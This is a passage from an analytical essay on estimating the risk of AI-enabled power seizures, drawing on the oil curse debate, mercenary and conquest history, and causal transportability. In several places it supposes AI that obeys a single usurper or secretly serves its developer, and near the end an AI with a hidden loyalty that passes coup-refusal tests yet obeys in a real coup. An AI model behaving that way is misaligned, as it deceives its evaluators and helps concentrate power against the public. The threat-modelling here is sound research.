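Political scientists disagree about whether oil damages democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries that rely on oil may also differ from others in lasting ways that researchers had not measured. They assembled data going back to 1800, controlled for fixed differences between countries, much as Acemoglu and his co-authors had done for income, and found no sign of a "resource curse".

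Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the relationship had changed. They found no strong evidence of an oil curse before the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often as the larger producers. They attribute the change to governments nationalising the industry, mainly in the 1970s. Until then, a handful of Western companies had kept most of the profits, so rulers did not receive the oil money that could free them from depending on taxpayers.

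They also found that Haber and Menaldo had made a simpler mistake by not comparing states that relied on natural resources with countries without oil. Most of the 53 resource-reliant states had become more democratic over time, and Haber and Menaldo counted only eight as possibly cursed. But countries without oil had become more democratic by a wider margin, so the proper comparison pointed towards a resource curse.

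This dispute is a real example of what people fear about coup statistics. A strong effect began near the end of a long period, so data from the whole period hid it, and adding more old data made it harder to see. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have found the oil curse in the record, because it had barely begun, but asking who received the oil money and what would happen if governments took it over could have warned her.

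The results are more reassuring for established democracies. Wiens and colleagues studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They found that greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic, an effect that built up over time, but made no appreciable difference to whether democracies survived. They suggest that countries such as Norway, Canada and the United States already had institutions that could hold leaders to account before the resource revenue arrived. Other researchers had reached less reassuring conclusions about democracies, and with 72 changes from democracy to autocracy in its data, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

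This is the best evidence available for a low q, but it covers only citizens' loss of leverage as taxpayers. Norway's oil pays for public services but doesn't replace its soldiers, judges or officials. The comparison is also imperfect because AI profits go first to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. A government that depended on three AI companies for most of its revenue would still have to bargain with those companies rather than with its citizens. It would become more like an oil state if it took over the companies or their profits.

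### Hired soldiers and foreign troops

Rulers have often avoided depending on local soldiers by recruiting people with no ties to the country. In thirteenth-century Egypt, Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built a force of mamluks, slave soldiers bought abroad. In 1250, some months after he died, they killed his heir and took power, and mamluk sultans governed Egypt until 1517. The soldiers had no local loyalties to stop them from either obeying the sultan or replacing his family.

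The Comoros, a small group of islands off East Africa, provide a modern case. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard landed there with about fifty men, overthrew the government and restored a former president, Ahmed Abdallah. Denard's men then ran the presidential guard for eleven years. In 1989 Abdallah was shot dead in his palace while Denard was in the room, and Denard left only when France sent troops. He returned in 1995 with about thirty men and captured another president, but French troops removed him again.

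Foreign troops can also keep a ruler in office when local soldiers might not. Bahrain's monarchy recruits many of its police and soldiers abroad, and in March 2011 it crushed mass protests after Saudi troops and Emirati police arrived to support it. A month earlier in Egypt, an army made up largely of local conscripts had declined to save Hosni Mubarak. The contrast fits the idea that soldiers are more willing to act against protesters they have no ties to. But two countries can't establish a rule, especially as Bahrain's rulers also had a powerful neighbour determined to keep them in place.

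These cases are more useful for estimating whether resistance fails than whether control lasts. A hired force won't refuse orders out of sympathy with the people on the other side, but it has its own interests and can demand more money, change sides or take over. AI that obeyed one person would remove both problems for the usurper, while AI that secretly served its developer would bring back the danger that the sultan's heir faced. Neither history can be used to calculate a rate, because Powell and Thyne's list leaves such cases out and people remember the ones that ended dramatically.

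### Small forces with better weapons

In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru, and killed thousands of his followers. They had horses, steel and guns. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army of about 25,000 under British command killed some 10,000 opponents and lost fewer than fifty of its own.

The Spanish conquest of the Inca empire and the British-led victory at Omdurman don't show that technology made cooperation unnecessary. The Spanish had many local allies after their first victory, and civil war had already divided the empire. Most of the soldiers on the winning side at Omdurman were Egyptian and Sudanese. Better weapons let a small group win battles, but governing afterwards took local soldiers, clerks and tax collectors. An AI workforce could do some of that work in addition to the fighting, so a usurper with a comparable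 technological lead may be able to do more than these conquests suggest.

They may also overstate it, because successful conquerors are more likely to be remembered than failed ones. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528 with much the same equipment as Pizarro, and only four survived. Both men also attacked foreign societies with little experience of their weapons, whereas a company executive in the United States would face a government that buys the same kind of AI and rivals that build it.

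| Past case | Whose help the ruler could do without | Whose help the ruler still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rentier states | Most taxpayers | Soldiers, officials and buyers for the oil |
| Hired or foreign troops | Local soldiers | The hired force, or the government that sent the troops |
| Small forces with better weapons | Most of an army | Local allies, then people to run the country |

No ruler in the table could do without everyone. The cases still help, because AI may also remove some kinds of dependence before others, and a forecaster can divide w accordingly. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that AI frees rulers only from taxpayers and workers, and a 20% chance that it frees them from soldiers and officials too. The evidence from oil states persuades her to use a q of 1% for the first possibility, and she keeps 30% for the second. With h at 0.5%, her estimate is

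0.5 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.6%

If she had applied the 30% to the whole 50%, she would have got 15%. The research on oil more than halved her answer, but nearly all of the remainder comes from the 30%, which she can't check against that research.

### When a finding carries over

Medical researchers face a related problem when they test a treatment in one city and want to use it in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this transportability and work out which assumptions justify applying the result of an experiment to a population where nobody has run one.

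In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, they can weight the effect at each age in Los Angeles by the share of New Yorkers who are that age. Suppose the treatment helps 60% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. It would then help 40% of people in a city where half are older, and 30% in a city where three quarters are.

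Now suppose the researchers recorded people's language skill instead of their age. Skill doesn't influence the treatment, but it tends to vary with age. If the cities differ in skill because New Yorkers are older, the researchers should adjust for the difference, but if New Yorkers are no older and just learn the language sooner, they should use the Los Angeles result unchanged. The skill records could look identical in both situations, so the researchers can't choose the right calculation without knowing why the cities differ.

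As Bermeo argued, income may be a stand-in for the social relations that restrain would-be autocrats. If AI doubled American income while weakening those relations, a forecaster who adjusted only for income would lower her estimate of the risk when she should raise it.

Pearl and Bareinboim represent causes as arrows in a diagram and add a marker wherever the process might differ between the two populations. Leaving out a marker assumes that the process there is the same in both. If every part of the diagram has a marker, the old study is no help.

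For AI-enabled seizures, the stages at which others detect and resist the plot clearly need markers. It is less clear whether the decision to try needs one. Human ambition may stay the same, but better odds would lead more people to try. The break-even chance of success for a leader with a given amount to gain and lose might carry over from past cases. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) defends this general approach, arguing that researchers who build a model from an explicit theory can estimate its basic quantities in one setting and use them in a related one.

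The coup model by Baker and colleagues is of this type, but it can't yet supply the missing quantity. When they made regimes weaker in one simulation, the number of country-years with a successful coup rose from 173 to about 200. The number with any attempt stayed at 398, because a regime's weakness doesn't make attempts more likely in the model. A forecaster who used it to represent AI that weakened resistance to coups would therefore miss the extra attempts that weaker resistance would encourage.

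Adjusting the Los Angeles result required knowing the ages of New Yorkers. Forecasters of AI-enabled power seizure lack the equivalent data, because nobody has observed a country where a usurper needs no one's help. A forecaster can use the mathematics to work out which numbers she is missing, but she has to find them somewhere else.

### Whether the adjustments are guesses disguised as data

A sceptic can say that all this replaces a record of real events with invented numbers. The historical hazard comes from thousands of country-years, while the 50% for w and the 30% for q have no particular source. Multiplying them makes the resulting 15% look like a finding. *Where the Model Frequently Meets the Road* (2022) describes a similar instinct among scholars who work with case studies, who think a researcher must justify generalising beyond the cases studied.

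In *The nontrivial probability gambit*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) makes a sharper version of this complaint about arguments concerning the very long-term future. He objects to people who answer criticism of an implausible claim by giving it a 1% chance and then showing that 1% is enough for their conclusion. Anyone can do the same with other invented claims, including ones that point in the opposite direction, so he wants arguments for the probability itself. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticised, replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, not arguing for any particular number.

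Thorstad's demand is fair when applied to coups, but the tactic he describes is less effective there. It relies on multiplying a small probability by enormous stakes, whereas the mixture formula produces only a probability. A w of 1% with a q of 30% adds 0.3 percentage points, which would alarm few people. To reach 10% or 15%, the forecaster has to defend substantial values for both. The complaint regains its force if she multiplies a small result by the harm of a permanent dictatorship.

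The sceptic's estimate also rests on assumptions, since using the historical hazard without adjustment amounts to setting w at zero, or q equal to h. In a diagram like those of Pearl and Bareinboim, it means leaving out every marker. They remark that researchers like to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption attracts criticism. Someone who says that rich democracies don't have coups has assumed a value for w, just as a forecaster who writes down 50% has, but hasn't stated it where the sceptic could criticise it.

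That answers the objection that the estimate disguises guesswork only if the forecaster says which inputs come from counts and which from judgement, and gives the range of answers that reasonable guesses produce. With w between 10% and 90% and q between 1% and 30%, the answer ranges from 0.55% to 27%, which shows that the historical data did little to determine the result.

New measurements could narrow the range more than further study of past coups. Forethought recommends that several independent groups test whether AI systems follow rules against helping with a coup. Testers could give a military system many versions of the order that Kwak says he received in Seoul and count how often it refused. They could repeat the test after each update and with different people giving the orders. This would give direct evidence about the stage where history is least useful. But it would have its own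 transportability problem, since a system with a secret loyalty might refuse in every test and still obey during a real coup.
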